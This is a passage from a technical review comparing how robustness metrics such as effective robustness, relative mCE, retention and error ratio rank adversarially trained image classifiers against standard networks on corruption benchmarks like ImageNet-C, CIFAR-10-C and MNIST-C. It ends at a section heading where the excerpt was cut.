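Taori and colleagues applied both measures to 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Their testbed includes 78 standard models, 86 with an intervention meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on substantially more data. The study's best-known results for adversarially trained models come from two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

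Each test starts with one video frame, called the anchor frame. Clean accuracy is the share of anchor frames that the model classifies correctly. Shifted accuracy is the share for which the model also correctly classifies all the neighbouring frames (up to 20) that people judged similar. It therefore measures whether a model stays correct through small natural changes.

| Test | Average ρ, adversarially trained models | Average τ, adversarially trained ResNet-50s |
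|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 | −8.5 |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 | −0.7 |

The models lie well above the trend line, but on average the ResNet-50s do worse under the shift than a ResNet-50 without adversarial training. The two columns average over different groups of models, because τ can be computed only when there is a matching model without the intervention. Taori and colleagues also report the average ρ for the ResNet-50 versions alone, which is somewhat lower, at +4.3 and +3.9.

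The frames in these tests have no added noise, blur or fog, so the tests don't measure corruption robustness. The worst-frame rule is also closer to an adversarial attack than to an average over corruptions. Adversarial training aims to keep a model's answers stable under small changes, so a positive ρ is less surprising here than it would be on foggy images.

### Adversarially trained models on image corruptions

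Taori and colleagues average accuracy over 38 corruption settings, which cover 19 types of corruption from the ImageNet-C family and greyscale conversion. Most types appear twice, once from the published files and once computed in memory by the researchers, because JPEG compression in the files can affect the results. The averages therefore differ slightly from those over the 15 standard types. ResNet-50, for example, averages 41.6% over the 38 settings and 39.1% over the standard types.

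They find that several models with robustness interventions have substantial effective robustness (ρ) to the averaged corruptions. However, this only weakly predicts effective robustness to natural changes in the data. Among the nonstandard models, the correlation between ρ on corruptions and ρ on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, is only 0.24.

Their appendix lists clean and corruption accuracy for about 80 standard models, which is enough to refit the line. It has a slope of 1.41 and an intercept of −1.85 on the logit scale, and it explains 92% of the variance in rescaled corruption accuracy. Selected points on it are:

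| Clean accuracy | Expected corruption accuracy | Expected accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21.8% | 38.2 points |
| 68% | 31.2% | 36.8 points |
| 76% | 44.3% | 31.7 points |
| 84% | 61.8% | 22.2 points |

In this larger collection, more accurate standard models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy under corruption. An adversarially trained model with 60% clean accuracy would therefore have a positive ρ even if its gap were a few points larger than that of a typical standard model with 76% clean accuracy. Comparing the two gaps directly would make the adversarially trained model look less robust than comparing it with the trend line would.

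The same table includes seven models trained adversarially without added random noise: four ResNet-50s, two ResNet-152s and a ResNeXt-101. All seven lie above the refitted line, by about 7 to 12 points, and the smallest and largest gaps are both for ResNet-50s. But the best of the seven labels 40.9% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. As on video frames, the adversarially trained models have a positive ρ but lower accuracy than without adversarial training.

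One of the ResNet-152s shows how the two results fit together. The ordinary ResNet-152 has 78.3% clean and 47.8% corruption accuracy, and the adversarially trained one has 62.3% and 35.8%. ρ is 12.7 points higher for the adversarially trained network (+11.6 versus −1.1), but the line drops by 24.7 points over the same change in clean accuracy, so τ is 12.7 − 24.7 = −12.0. This τ is approximate because the two networks come from different research groups and their training may differ in other ways.

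Training on adversarial examples can also improve both clean and corruption accuracy. AdvProp adds adversarial images to ordinary training and normalizes them separately from the clean ones. The testbed has matched pairs of EfficientNets, a family of networks in graded sizes, trained with and without AdvProp. In all eight pairs, from the smallest size (B0) to B7, AdvProp raises corruption accuracy, by 1.7 to 6.2 points. With AdvProp, B5 goes from 83.6% to 84.3% clean accuracy and from 62.3% to 67.8% corruption accuracy, which is about 5 points above the refitted line. AdvProp is designed more to improve classification than to resist attacks, and it largely avoids the loss of clean accuracy that makes τ negative for the other models.

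These averages combine gains on some corruptions with losses on others. Taori and colleagues note that adversarially trained models become less robust to corruptions that alter an image smoothly over large areas, such as contrast changes. A positive ρ for the average therefore does not show that adversarial training helps with every type of corruption.

### Few standard models have low clean accuracy

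Standard models typically lie two to three points from the refitted line, and some lie much further. For example, GoogLeNet and VGG-13 have nearly the same clean accuracy (69.8% and 69.9%), but their corruption accuracies are 38.8% and 28.5%. Neither had any robustness intervention. This ten-point difference is as large as the ρ of many adversarially trained models.

The choice of standard models can also change the sign of ρ. With this testbed's accuracies, ResNet-50 lies 1.5 points above a line fitted to the seven architectures that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, but 3.0 points below a line fitted to all the standard models. The images and the network are the same in both calculations, so the change comes only from the other models used to fit the line.

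The line is least certain at the clean accuracies that many adversarially trained models have. Only six of the standard models on the list fall below 67%:

| Standard model | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | ρ on the refitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.6% | +3.0 |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 58.1% | 20.2% | +0.3 |
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 58.2% | 20.2% | +0.2 |
| ShuffleNet, half width | 60.6% | 23.6% | +1.3 |
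| ResNet-50, semi-supervised with image rotation | 60.9% | 26.4% | +3.7 |
| ResNet-50, semi-supervised with the exemplar method | 61.6% | 33.9% | +10.4 |

Four of these models are either old or designed to be very small. The two ResNet-50s were trained partly on unlabeled images, so it is debatable whether they count as standard. The last model matters most for judging adversarial training because it has a ρ of about 10 points without any, similar to the adversarially trained models with comparable clean accuracy.

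All six models lie on or above the line, on average about three points above it. The true relationship may therefore curve at this end. If it does, a straight line's predictions are too low there, which makes less accurate models look more robust than they are. Leaving out the six models doesn't solve the problem, because the line then extends well beyond its data. Its prediction at 60% clean accuracy drops from 21.8% to 18.8%, which would add three points to the ρ of any adversarially trained model at that accuracy.

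A less accurate version of a modern network may be a better baseline. Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on between half and one thirty-second of the ImageNet images, which lowered clean accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Miller and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 when they trained on as little as 1% of the images, stopped training early, or changed settings such as network size. Their models stayed on the trend line for one corruption, fog, and for several natural shifts. If this holds for other corruptions too, a ResNet-50 trained on fewer images would be a better baseline for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than AlexNet is.

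### Corruptions that follow a line and corruptions that do not

Even with well-chosen models, a trend line is useful only if clean accuracy predicts accuracy under the particular shift. Miller and colleagues tested whether it does on more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They measured the quality of each fit with R², the share of variance in rescaled accuracy that the line explains.

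| Shift from CIFAR-10 | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| Fog | 0.990 |
| Brightness | 0.940 |
| Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the images | 0.93 |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Under fog, a model's clean accuracy almost determines its accuracy, so even a small ρ is meaningful. Under Gaussian noise, clean accuracy explains less than half of the variance in accuracy. Standard models with the same clean accuracy can differ widely under this noise, so even a large ρ is weak evidence that a particular intervention worked. Miller and colleagues also found that, for every corruption, models' accuracies follow a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but they leave the reason as an open question.

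They explain part of the pattern with a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are two classes, and an example of class $y=\pm1$ is $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length one is correct with probability $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the signal $\mu$ by $a$, multiply the noise by $g$, and move the class means by an amount $c$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The accuracies before and after satisfy:

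$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}})+\frac{c\,(\theta\cdot\Delta)}{g\,\sigma}$$

The first term is a straight line on the probit scale with slope $a/g$. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the random direction. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so this term is close to zero and all classifiers lie close to the same line. For example, if the signal shrinks to 70% of its strength and the noise stays the same, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy should have about 82% accuracy after the shift.

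The derivation requires the noise before the shift to be equally strong in every direction. If it is stronger in some directions than in others, adding equal noise everywhere changes their relative strengths, and the classifiers no longer fall on a common line. Those that rely on directions that had little noise lose more accuracy than others with the same clean accuracy. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, which would explain why ordinary Gaussian noise gives such a poor fit. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the added noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

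The trend line can be unreliable for noise, the corruption type on which adversarial training can bring its largest gains, as it did for the VGG-16 that Yu and colleagues tested. An average over all corruption types mixes noise with fog and brightness, where the line fits well. Fitting a separate line for each type and reporting its R² would be more informative than fitting one line to the average.

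Averaging over severities also hides differences. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model that outperforms another at one strength of a shift can lose its advantage when the shift becomes only slightly stronger. So two models with the same average and the same ρ may behave differently under heavy fog.

Outside the corruption benchmarks, models with higher clean accuracy sometimes do no better under distribution shift, or even do worse. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on those hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data and irrelevant input features can together make the correlation negative. They also prove a lower bound on the error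 of linear classifiers under shift in such a setting. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports negative correlations in real-world data too.

More recent architectures also depart from a common trend. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers on gradually stronger shifts, such as snow and a cartoon style. On these shifts, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern training recipe, despite ConvNeXt's higher clean accuracy. Larger models tended to be more robust, but *CNS-Bench* attributes part of that advantage to their higher clean accuracy. Controlling for clean accuracy therefore removes one source of difference between models but leaves the effects of architecture and training recipe.

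### Lines among adversarially trained models

Adversarially trained models also follow their own linear trends. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 such models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its dataset shifts include the 15 standard corruptions at five severities and, for each dataset, four test sets with natural changes. Accuracy on the shifted images had a strong linear relationship with accuracy on the original images, both with and without an adversarial attack. RobustBench had earlier reported such trends for only three shifts and 39 models, all ResNets or the related WideResNets. Li and colleagues argue that a linear trend is unsurprising among such similar models and more significant in their varied collection.

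Clean and shifted accuracy are closely related in the published CIFAR-10 results for 20 models trained against l-infinity attacks. Clean accuracy ranges from 83.3% to 95.2%, and shifted accuracy is always 16.2 to 18.9 points lower. Shifted accuracy here gives half its weight to corruptions and half to natural shifts, so it is not corruption accuracy in the usual sense.

Li and colleagues also report that adversarial training strengthens the correlation under corruptions. This may be because it makes models use more similar features. In the mathematical model above, noise disrupts the linear trend because some classifiers rely on weak directions that noise easily overwhelms. Adversarial training discourages reliance on such weak features, which could make the models more alike. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

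There are exceptions, again mostly under noise. One training method, HAT, lost 46 points of accuracy under attack when the images contained Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points. This loss was hard to predict from its ordinary accuracy. HAT's drop across all the dataset shifts was 18.7 points, close to that of the other models.

A trend line fitted to adversarially trained models can show that a training method handles corruptions unusually well compared with other adversarial training methods. Because every model used to fit the line was adversarially trained, it can't show whether adversarial training as a whole helps. A model could have a ρ of zero relative to this line and ten points relative to a line fitted to standard models.

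### Models trained on different data

Using the trend line also assumes that the clean test set is equally similar to every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines a case where this assumption fails. It compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set.

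With ImageNet as the clean test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the line for ImageNet models and seemed more robust. When the clean test set was drawn from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. In both cases, one group of models had been trained on data from a different source than the clean test set. That group scored lower on it, which lowered the group's expected accuracy under the shift and raised its apparent effective robustness.

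Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two clean test sets, one for each source of training data:

$$\beta(x,y)=\text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

With two clean test sets, the trend line becomes a plane, where $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two sets. In a comparison of models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on mixtures of the two, the ImageNet models had an average ρ of +3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 when the prediction used only CIFAR-10 accuracy. When it used both clean accuracies, their average ρ fell to +0.6, so most of their apparent robustness had come from the choice of clean test set.

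Models trained on different data can fall on the same line. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 stayed on the same line as models trained only on CIFAR-10, at least for CIFAR-10.2. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning followed another line. On a set of wildlife photographs, even fine-tuned models departed from the original trend.

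Adding training images is a common way to improve adversarially trained models, but it complicates comparing them with a trend line. If a model trained this way lies above a line fitted to standard models trained only on CIFAR-10, the extra images could be responsible instead of the adversarial training. A standard model trained on the same images would help separate the two effects.

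## Comparisons of one standard model with one robust model

Many papers on corruption robustness compare a standard network with an adversarially trained one released by another group, without using a trend line. They run both networks on a corruption benchmark and report which one labels more images correctly. The other measures can often be calculated from the published accuracies, and for some pairs, which network does better depends on the measure.

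### Two ResNet-50s on ImageNet-C

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared three such pairs on ImageNet-C:

| Architecture | Training of the robust network | Corruption accuracy, standard | Corruption accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-152 | adversarial | 45.0% | 35.0% |
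| AlexNet | universal adversarial | 21.1% | 22.2% |

Rusak and colleagues concluded that ordinary adversarial training "can strongly decrease the robustness towards common corruptions", where robustness means corruption accuracy. They remark elsewhere in the paper that an architecture's clean accuracy strongly influences its results on ImageNet-C, but they list no clean accuracies in this comparison. Other tables in the paper give clean accuracies for the ResNet-50 pair of 76.1% for the standard network and 60.5% for the adversarially trained one. The appendix also gives accuracies for each corruption type, so every measure defined earlier can be calculated. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical network discussed below.

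| Measure | Standard | Adversarially trained | Better | Standard with a fifth of its answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 60.5% | standard | 60.5% |
| Corruption accuracy | 39.2% | 29.1% | standard | 31.1% |
| mCE | 76.7 | 89.2 | standard | 87.5 |
| Retention | 51.5% | 48.0% | standard | 51.5% |
| Accuracy gap | 36.9 points | 31.4 points | robust | 29.4 points |
| Relative mCE | 105.0 | 83.7 | robust | 83.4 |
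| Error ratio | 2.55 | 1.80 | robust | 1.74 |
| ρ on the seven-model line | +1.9 | +7.5 | robust | +9.6 |

The same two networks thus show an improvement of 21 points in relative mCE but a loss of 10 points in corruption accuracy, so a paper that reported only one of these metrics could reach the opposite conclusion from a paper that reported only the other.

The large margin in relative mCE comes mostly from JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic stretching. Under JPEG compression, the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls only 4.2 points below its clean accuracy, while the standard network's falls 22.7 points. The differences for pixelation and elastic stretching are similar. AlexNet loses little accuracy on these three corruption types, so relative mCE gives them large weights. Without them, the standard network would score 98.8 and the robust one 94.5, a margin of about four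 points.

The line fitted to the seven networks in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* predicts 21.5% corruption accuracy for a standard model with 60.5% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network reaches 29.1%, so its ρ, the distance above the line, is +7.5 points. A line through only AlexNet and ResNet-50 predicts 23.9%, which gives a ρ of about +5, and a line through ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 predicts about 26%, which gives +3. ρ is positive in all three cases, but the choice of standard models can reduce it by more than half.

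Relative robustness, τ, is the difference in corruption accuracy, which is −10.1 points here. The network gained 5.6 points relative to the seven-model line, but the corruption accuracy predicted by the line fell by 15.7 points. Taori and colleagues count an intervention as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive, so this one was not useful by their rule.

The adversarially trained network's four wins prove little, because randomly spoiling the standard ResNet-50's answers, as in the earlier test of the measures, would have produced them too. If the standard network is made to answer wrongly on a random 20.5% of all images, clean or corrupted, its clean accuracy falls to 60.5%, matching the adversarially trained network's. Its corruption accuracy falls to 31.1%, which is still two points higher than the adversarially trained network's. When clean accuracy is equal, the gap, retention, the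 error ratio and ρ must all rank the two networks in the same order, and the spoiled network does better on each. The two are nearly level on relative mCE, which uses unequal weights.

The effects of adversarial training are quite different from those of random damage, though. The robust network labels 53.4% of pixelated images correctly, against 44.8% for the standard network, but only 5.8% of foggy images, against 45.8%. Averaging over corruptions obscures both the gain on pixelated images and the near-total failure on foggy ones.

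The 60.5% figure needs some caution because it comes from a table of accuracies under attack that lists the standard ResNet-50 at 75.2% instead of 76.1%, a difference Rusak and colleagues do not explain. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), which introduced the less compute-intensive form of adversarial training used for this network, reports 60.2% clean accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255, probably the same network. Differences of this size do not change which network each measure in the table favours. The gap would favour the standard network only if the robust network's clean accuracy were above 66.0%, and retention would favour the robust network only if that accuracy were below 56.5%.

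### Other ImageNet pairs

Rusak and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the adversarially trained ResNet-152, so its other scores are uncertain. It is still possible to ask what clean accuracy would reverse each verdict. Taking the standard ResNet-152's clean accuracy as 78.3%, the value in the testbed of Taori and colleagues, the answers are:

| Measure | The robust ResNet-152 wins if its clean accuracy is |
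|---|---|
| Corruption accuracy | never |
| Retention | below 61.0% |
| Accuracy gap | below 68.4% |
| Error ratio | below 74.4% |

Taori and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-152 with 62.3% clean accuracy. If the robust network in this pair is similar, it does better than the standard one on the gap and the error ratio and slightly worse on retention, as the ResNet-50 does. It also has denoising layers that the standard ResNet-152 lacks, so the two networks differ in architecture as well as training.

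A third pair shows the same pattern with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports a ResNet-50 trained adversarially at a radius of 16/255, with 51.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 95.5. The standard network has 75.8% clean accuracy and an mCE of 76.7. These mCE scores allow a rough estimate of corruption accuracy, because the average error was about 0.79 times mCE for both networks in the first ResNet-50 pair. By this estimate, the robust network labels about 24% of corrupted images correctly and the standard one about 39%. The robust network therefore has a smaller gap, about 27 points against 37, but lower retention, about 47% against 52%.

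Training on adversarial images can avoid the conflict between measures if it does not lower clean accuracy. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trains a network on clean and adversarial images together and reserves a small set of parameters for each kind:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.6% | 64.5% | 18.2 points | 78% | 2.05 |
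| With adversarial images and adapters | 83.4% | 69.5% | 13.8 points | 83% | 1.83 |

All the measures favour the second network here. Its clean accuracy rose by less than a point, which can explain very little of its five-point gain on corrupted images. Like the EfficientNets trained with AdvProp, it is much better evidence that adversarial images can help than any network with a smaller gap.

### Leaving out some of the corruptions

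The choice of corruptions can reverse a verdict without any change of measure. The AlexNet in the comparison by Rusak and colleagues went through universal adversarial training, which uses a single perturbation meant to fool the network on any image instead of a new one for each image. It beats the standard AlexNet over all 15 corruption types and loses once the three noise types are gone:

| Corruption types | AlexNet, standard | AlexNet, universal adversarial | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial |
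|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 21.1% | 22.2% | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Without noise | 23.9% | 23.1% | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| Without fog and contrast | 21.8% | 24.9% | 38.7% | 32.5% |

The mCE of the universally trained AlexNet similarly rises from 98.7 over all corruption types to 100.7 when noise is excluded. The standard AlexNet's mCE is 100 in both cases.

Rusak and colleagues report results without the noise types because their method trains on noise. Adversarial training does not, so readers have no obvious reason to discard its gains on these types. The universally trained AlexNet labels 18.5% of the noisy images correctly on average, compared with 9.9% for the standard one. Both figures are low, and an overall lead of about one point would not matter much in practice.

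Fog and contrast have even more influence, accounting for almost half of the corruption accuracy that the ResNet-50 lost through adversarial training. Without them, the robust network still trails the standard one by about six points in corruption accuracy, but its retention is higher, at 53.7% compared with 50.8%. Both corruptions belong in a benchmark of common corruptions, but retention was higher for the standard ResNet-50 only because of these two types out of 15, so that result is rather fragile.

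Results also differ between the ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 pairs for individual corruption types. Using 100 of the ImageNet classes, an earlier study by Kang and colleagues found that adversarial training helps with JPEG compression and elastic stretching. Rusak and colleagues say their own findings contradict this, since the ResNet-152's accuracy fell slightly on both corruptions. However, their ResNet-50 improved from 53.4% to 56.3% on JPEG compression and stayed level on elastic stretching, so their evidence against the earlier result is mixed.

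### CIFAR-10

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial robustness and robustness to noise should improve together. Their argument starts from a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. If an image lies at distance $d$ from the boundary, Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes it across with probability

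$$\mu=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation $\sigma$ however many pixels the image has.

With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest misclassified image is 0.23 away from the original. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A classifier can therefore be right on 99% of noisy images and still have an adversarial example very close to the original. If training doubled the distance to the boundary, the error rate under the same noise would fall from 1% to about two in a million. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate and the distance to the boundary for several real networks and found them close to this prediction.

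The argument gives a reason to expect adversarial training to help against noise, but it doesn't cover fog or blur, which are not random perturbations around the image. It also applies only to images that the network classifies correctly before corruption, so it doesn't account for the loss of clean accuracy.

Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to compare a standard WideResNet with the adversarially trained one that Mądry and colleagues had released. They averaged over 15 corruption types, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of the standard set's Gaussian noise and frost.

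| Corruption group | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 58.5% | 77.8% |
| Blur (5 types) | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Weather (3 types) | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Digital (4 types) | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| All 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% |

The adversarially trained network has higher corruption accuracy and lower clean accuracy than the standard one, so every measure that does not depend on the weights given to corruption types must favour it. The standard network's clean accuracy is 95%. Ford and colleagues do not tabulate clean accuracy for the adversarially trained network, but it is probably close to the roughly 87% that the network scores on the mildest fog and contrast changes. If so, accuracy falls by about 6 points under corruption for the adversarially trained network and 19 for the standard one, and they retain about 93% and 80% of their clean accuracy, respectively.

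This result conflicts with the ImageNet comparisons whichever measure is used, because adversarial training changed the networks' corruption accuracy in opposite directions. One relevant difference is that the CIFAR-10 network lost roughly one in twelve of its correct answers on clean images after adversarial training, while the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost one in five. When the loss is smaller, a gain on noise can more easily raise the average accuracy across corruptions.

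The CIFAR-10 gain also comes from only a few corruption types. Without the three noise types, the lead shrinks from almost five points to one. That remaining point is due entirely to frosted glass, on which accuracy rises from 51.1% to 80.2%. On the other eleven types, the standard network is ahead by 1.5 points on average. Ford and colleagues report that, at the highest severity, adversarial training lowers accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2% on fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% on contrast. The ImageNet networks also did worst on these two types, so both studies find the same weaknesses in adversarial training even though their average results disagree.

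Ford and colleagues also found that preparing the test images differently can change a comparison. They trained an Inception network on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise. When they applied fog in memory, this network was six percentage points less accurate than the standard one. On the published ImageNet-C files, which are lightly compressed, the two networks were equally accurate. They used noise training rather than adversarial training, but comparisons of adversarially trained networks could be just as sensitive to image preparation.

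### Handwritten digits

On MNIST-C, adversarially trained networks do clearly worse than standard ones. Mu and Gilmer compared a standard convolutional network, Conv1, with two networks of other architectures, one trained on adversarial images from projected gradient descent (PGD) and the other on images from a second network that learns to generate attacks (GAN). As before, the corruption accuracies exclude the clean test set.

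| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap | Error ratio | Relative mCE | Relative mCE without brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1, standard | 99.2% | 90.7% | 8.5 points | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Conv2, PGD | 98.4% | 78.8% | 19.6 points | 13.2 | 449 | 279 |
| Conv3, PGD | 98.5% | 77.5% | 20.9 points | 14.5 | 579 | 289 |
| Conv3, GAN | 98.9% | 80.0% | 19.0 points | 18.7 | 497 | 277 |

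The standard network does better on every measure, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. The adversarially trained networks make a little over twice as many errors on corrupted digits as the standard network. They are four to six times worse by relative mCE, while Conv2 is only about 10% worse by error ratio. The ranking of the three adversarially trained networks also varies. The one trained against generated attacks is the best of them by corruption accuracy, the worst by error ratio and in the middle by relative mCE.

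Brightness produces most of the spread in relative mCE. Brightening the images lowers Conv1's accuracy by 1.9 points, but it lowers the accuracy of Conv3 with PGD by 88.1 points, to 10.4%, which is about the level of guessing. Dividing 88.1 by 1.9 and expressing the result as a percentage gives a score of more than 4,600 for this corruption type, which contributes 309 of the network's 579 points after averaging over the 15 types. A point of accuracy lost on brightness raises relative mCE about 23 times as much as a point lost on shifted digits, which are hard for Conv1. Without brightness, the three adversarially trained networks have similar scores, from 277 to 289.

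Mu and Gilmer point out that nearly all MNIST pixels are close to either black or white, and that earlier work found an adversarially trained network had learned to round each pixel to one or the other. A small change cannot move a black pixel past the midpoint, so rounding defeats the attack. Rounding would also explain the failure on brightened images, where the black background may end up on the white side of the midpoint.

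Ford and colleagues found the same weakness under other kinds of noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the adversarially trained MNIST network reached 78.2% accuracy and the standard one 96.9%. Noise of that size pushes about one pixel in twenty past the midpoint between black and white, and rounding then makes those pixels fully black or fully white. With pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, the adversarially trained network reached 27.5% and the standard one 81.4%. However, the adversarially trained network did better on randomly warped digits, with 93.2% against 89.5%. These results are better evidence of a shortcut available on MNIST than of what adversarial training would do for photographs.

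Mu and Gilmer compared networks that differ in architecture as well as in training. Rusak and colleagues provide better-matched pairs, in which each robust MNIST network has a standard counterpart with the same architecture. Two of the robust networks were adversarially trained, and the third was trained to minimize a guaranteed upper limit on the damage an attacker can do. Each cell gives the standard network first and the robust one second.

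| Robust training | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Accuracy gap | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 99.1%, 98.5% | 86.9%, 75.6% | 12.2, 22.9 | 88%, 77% | 14.6, 16.3 |
| Adversarial, l2 | 99.5%, 99.0% | 89.8%, 87.0% | 9.7, 12.0 | 90%, 88% | 20.4, 13.0 |
| Guaranteed limit | 98.8%, 98.2% | 74.3%, 68.6% | 24.5, 29.6 | 75%, 70% | 21.4, 17.4 |

In the second and third pairs, the robust network has the better error ratio but does worse on every other measure. The l2 network is worse on both test sets, with twice as many clean errors as its counterpart (1.0% instead of 0.5%) and about a quarter more errors on corrupted digits. Its ratio is lower because its clean errors increase by a larger factor than its errors on corrupted digits.

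The l2 network loses 2.8 points of corruption accuracy, compared with 11.3 for the l-infinity network. About half of the l2 network's loss comes from brightness, where its accuracy falls from 95% to 72%. The l-infinity network's accuracy falls from 88% to 27%. The type of adversarial training evidently matters, so a conclusion about one robust network may not hold for another.

### Adversarial logit pairing and prediction flips

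Rusak and colleagues say that their ImageNet results conflict with the earlier CIFAR-10-C comparison by Ford and colleagues and with an earlier study by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They describe the latter as finding that adversarial logit pairing increases robustness to corruptions on Tiny ImageNet-C, a version of the benchmark with smaller images. Adversarial logit pairing adds a training penalty when the network's raw outputs for an image differ from those for an adversarially altered copy.

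The original result concerns something else. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* reports it for Tiny ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark made of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The main measure is the flip probability, the chance that the network's answer changes between neighbouring frames. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, with $x_j^{(i)}$ as frame $j$ of sequence $i$, it is

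$$\text{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)\neq f\big(x_{j-1}^{(i)}\big)\right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer and the bracket counts 1 for a change and 0 otherwise. In noise sequences, the comparison is with the clean first frame instead of the previous one.

The formula for flip probability doesn't use the correct label, so a classifier that always answers "goldfish" gets the best possible score, zero. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with adversarial logit pairing lowered the average flip probability by 41%. It also lowered a second measure, of how much the network's five most likely answers change, by 40%, but that measure doesn't use the correct label either. The network's answers became more stable, but these scores don't show whether it labelled more corrupted images correctly.

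A model whose predictions change less often is not always more accurate on corrupted images. Among the standard networks in the same paper, VGG-19's predictions flip less often than ResNet-18's (66.9 against 72.8, relative to AlexNet at 100), but its mCE is worse (88.9 against 84.7). Networks that process an image at several scales at once lowered mCE without noticeably reducing flips.

Adversarial logit pairing is also a doubtful example of successful adversarial training. Other researchers later broke it with stronger attacks, as Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge, though they suggest that its benefits for ordinary perturbations may still be real. Ford and colleagues propose accuracy in Gaussian noise as an easy check on such defences, since several others that had failed against stronger attacks also did not improve accuracy in noise. For adversarial logit pairing, that check would have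 provided the corruption accuracy that flip probability does not measure.

Ford and colleagues make a similar claim, that Hendrycks and Dietterich had seen adversarial training improve corruption robustness on Tiny ImageNet. The main experiments in the 2018 version they cite cover denoising, smaller and larger networks, contrast equalization and training for stable outputs under random noise, but not adversarial training. Ford and colleagues may have had another draft in mind. Of the two studies that seemed to contradict the ImageNet results, only the CIFAR-10-C comparison measured corruption accuracy.

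## Experiments that vary the strength of adversarial training

A sweep trains the same architecture at several perturbation radii ε, whereas comparing one standard network with one adversarially trained network tests only a single radius. The sweep shows how clean and corruption accuracy change together as the training attack gets stronger, and so where the measures of robustness start to give conflicting results.

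Clean accuracy usually falls as ε grows, and when it does, every measure except corruption accuracy itself can stay the same even if corruption accuracy also falls. For a network with 90% clean and 80% corruption accuracy, losing one point of clean accuracy offsets a loss of 0.89 points of corruption accuracy under retention, 1 point under the accuracy gap and 2 points under the error ratio. If clean accuracy falls steadily with ε, the radius with the smallest gap is therefore at or above the radius with the highest corruption accuracy, and it may be far above it.

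### Small radii on CIFAR-10

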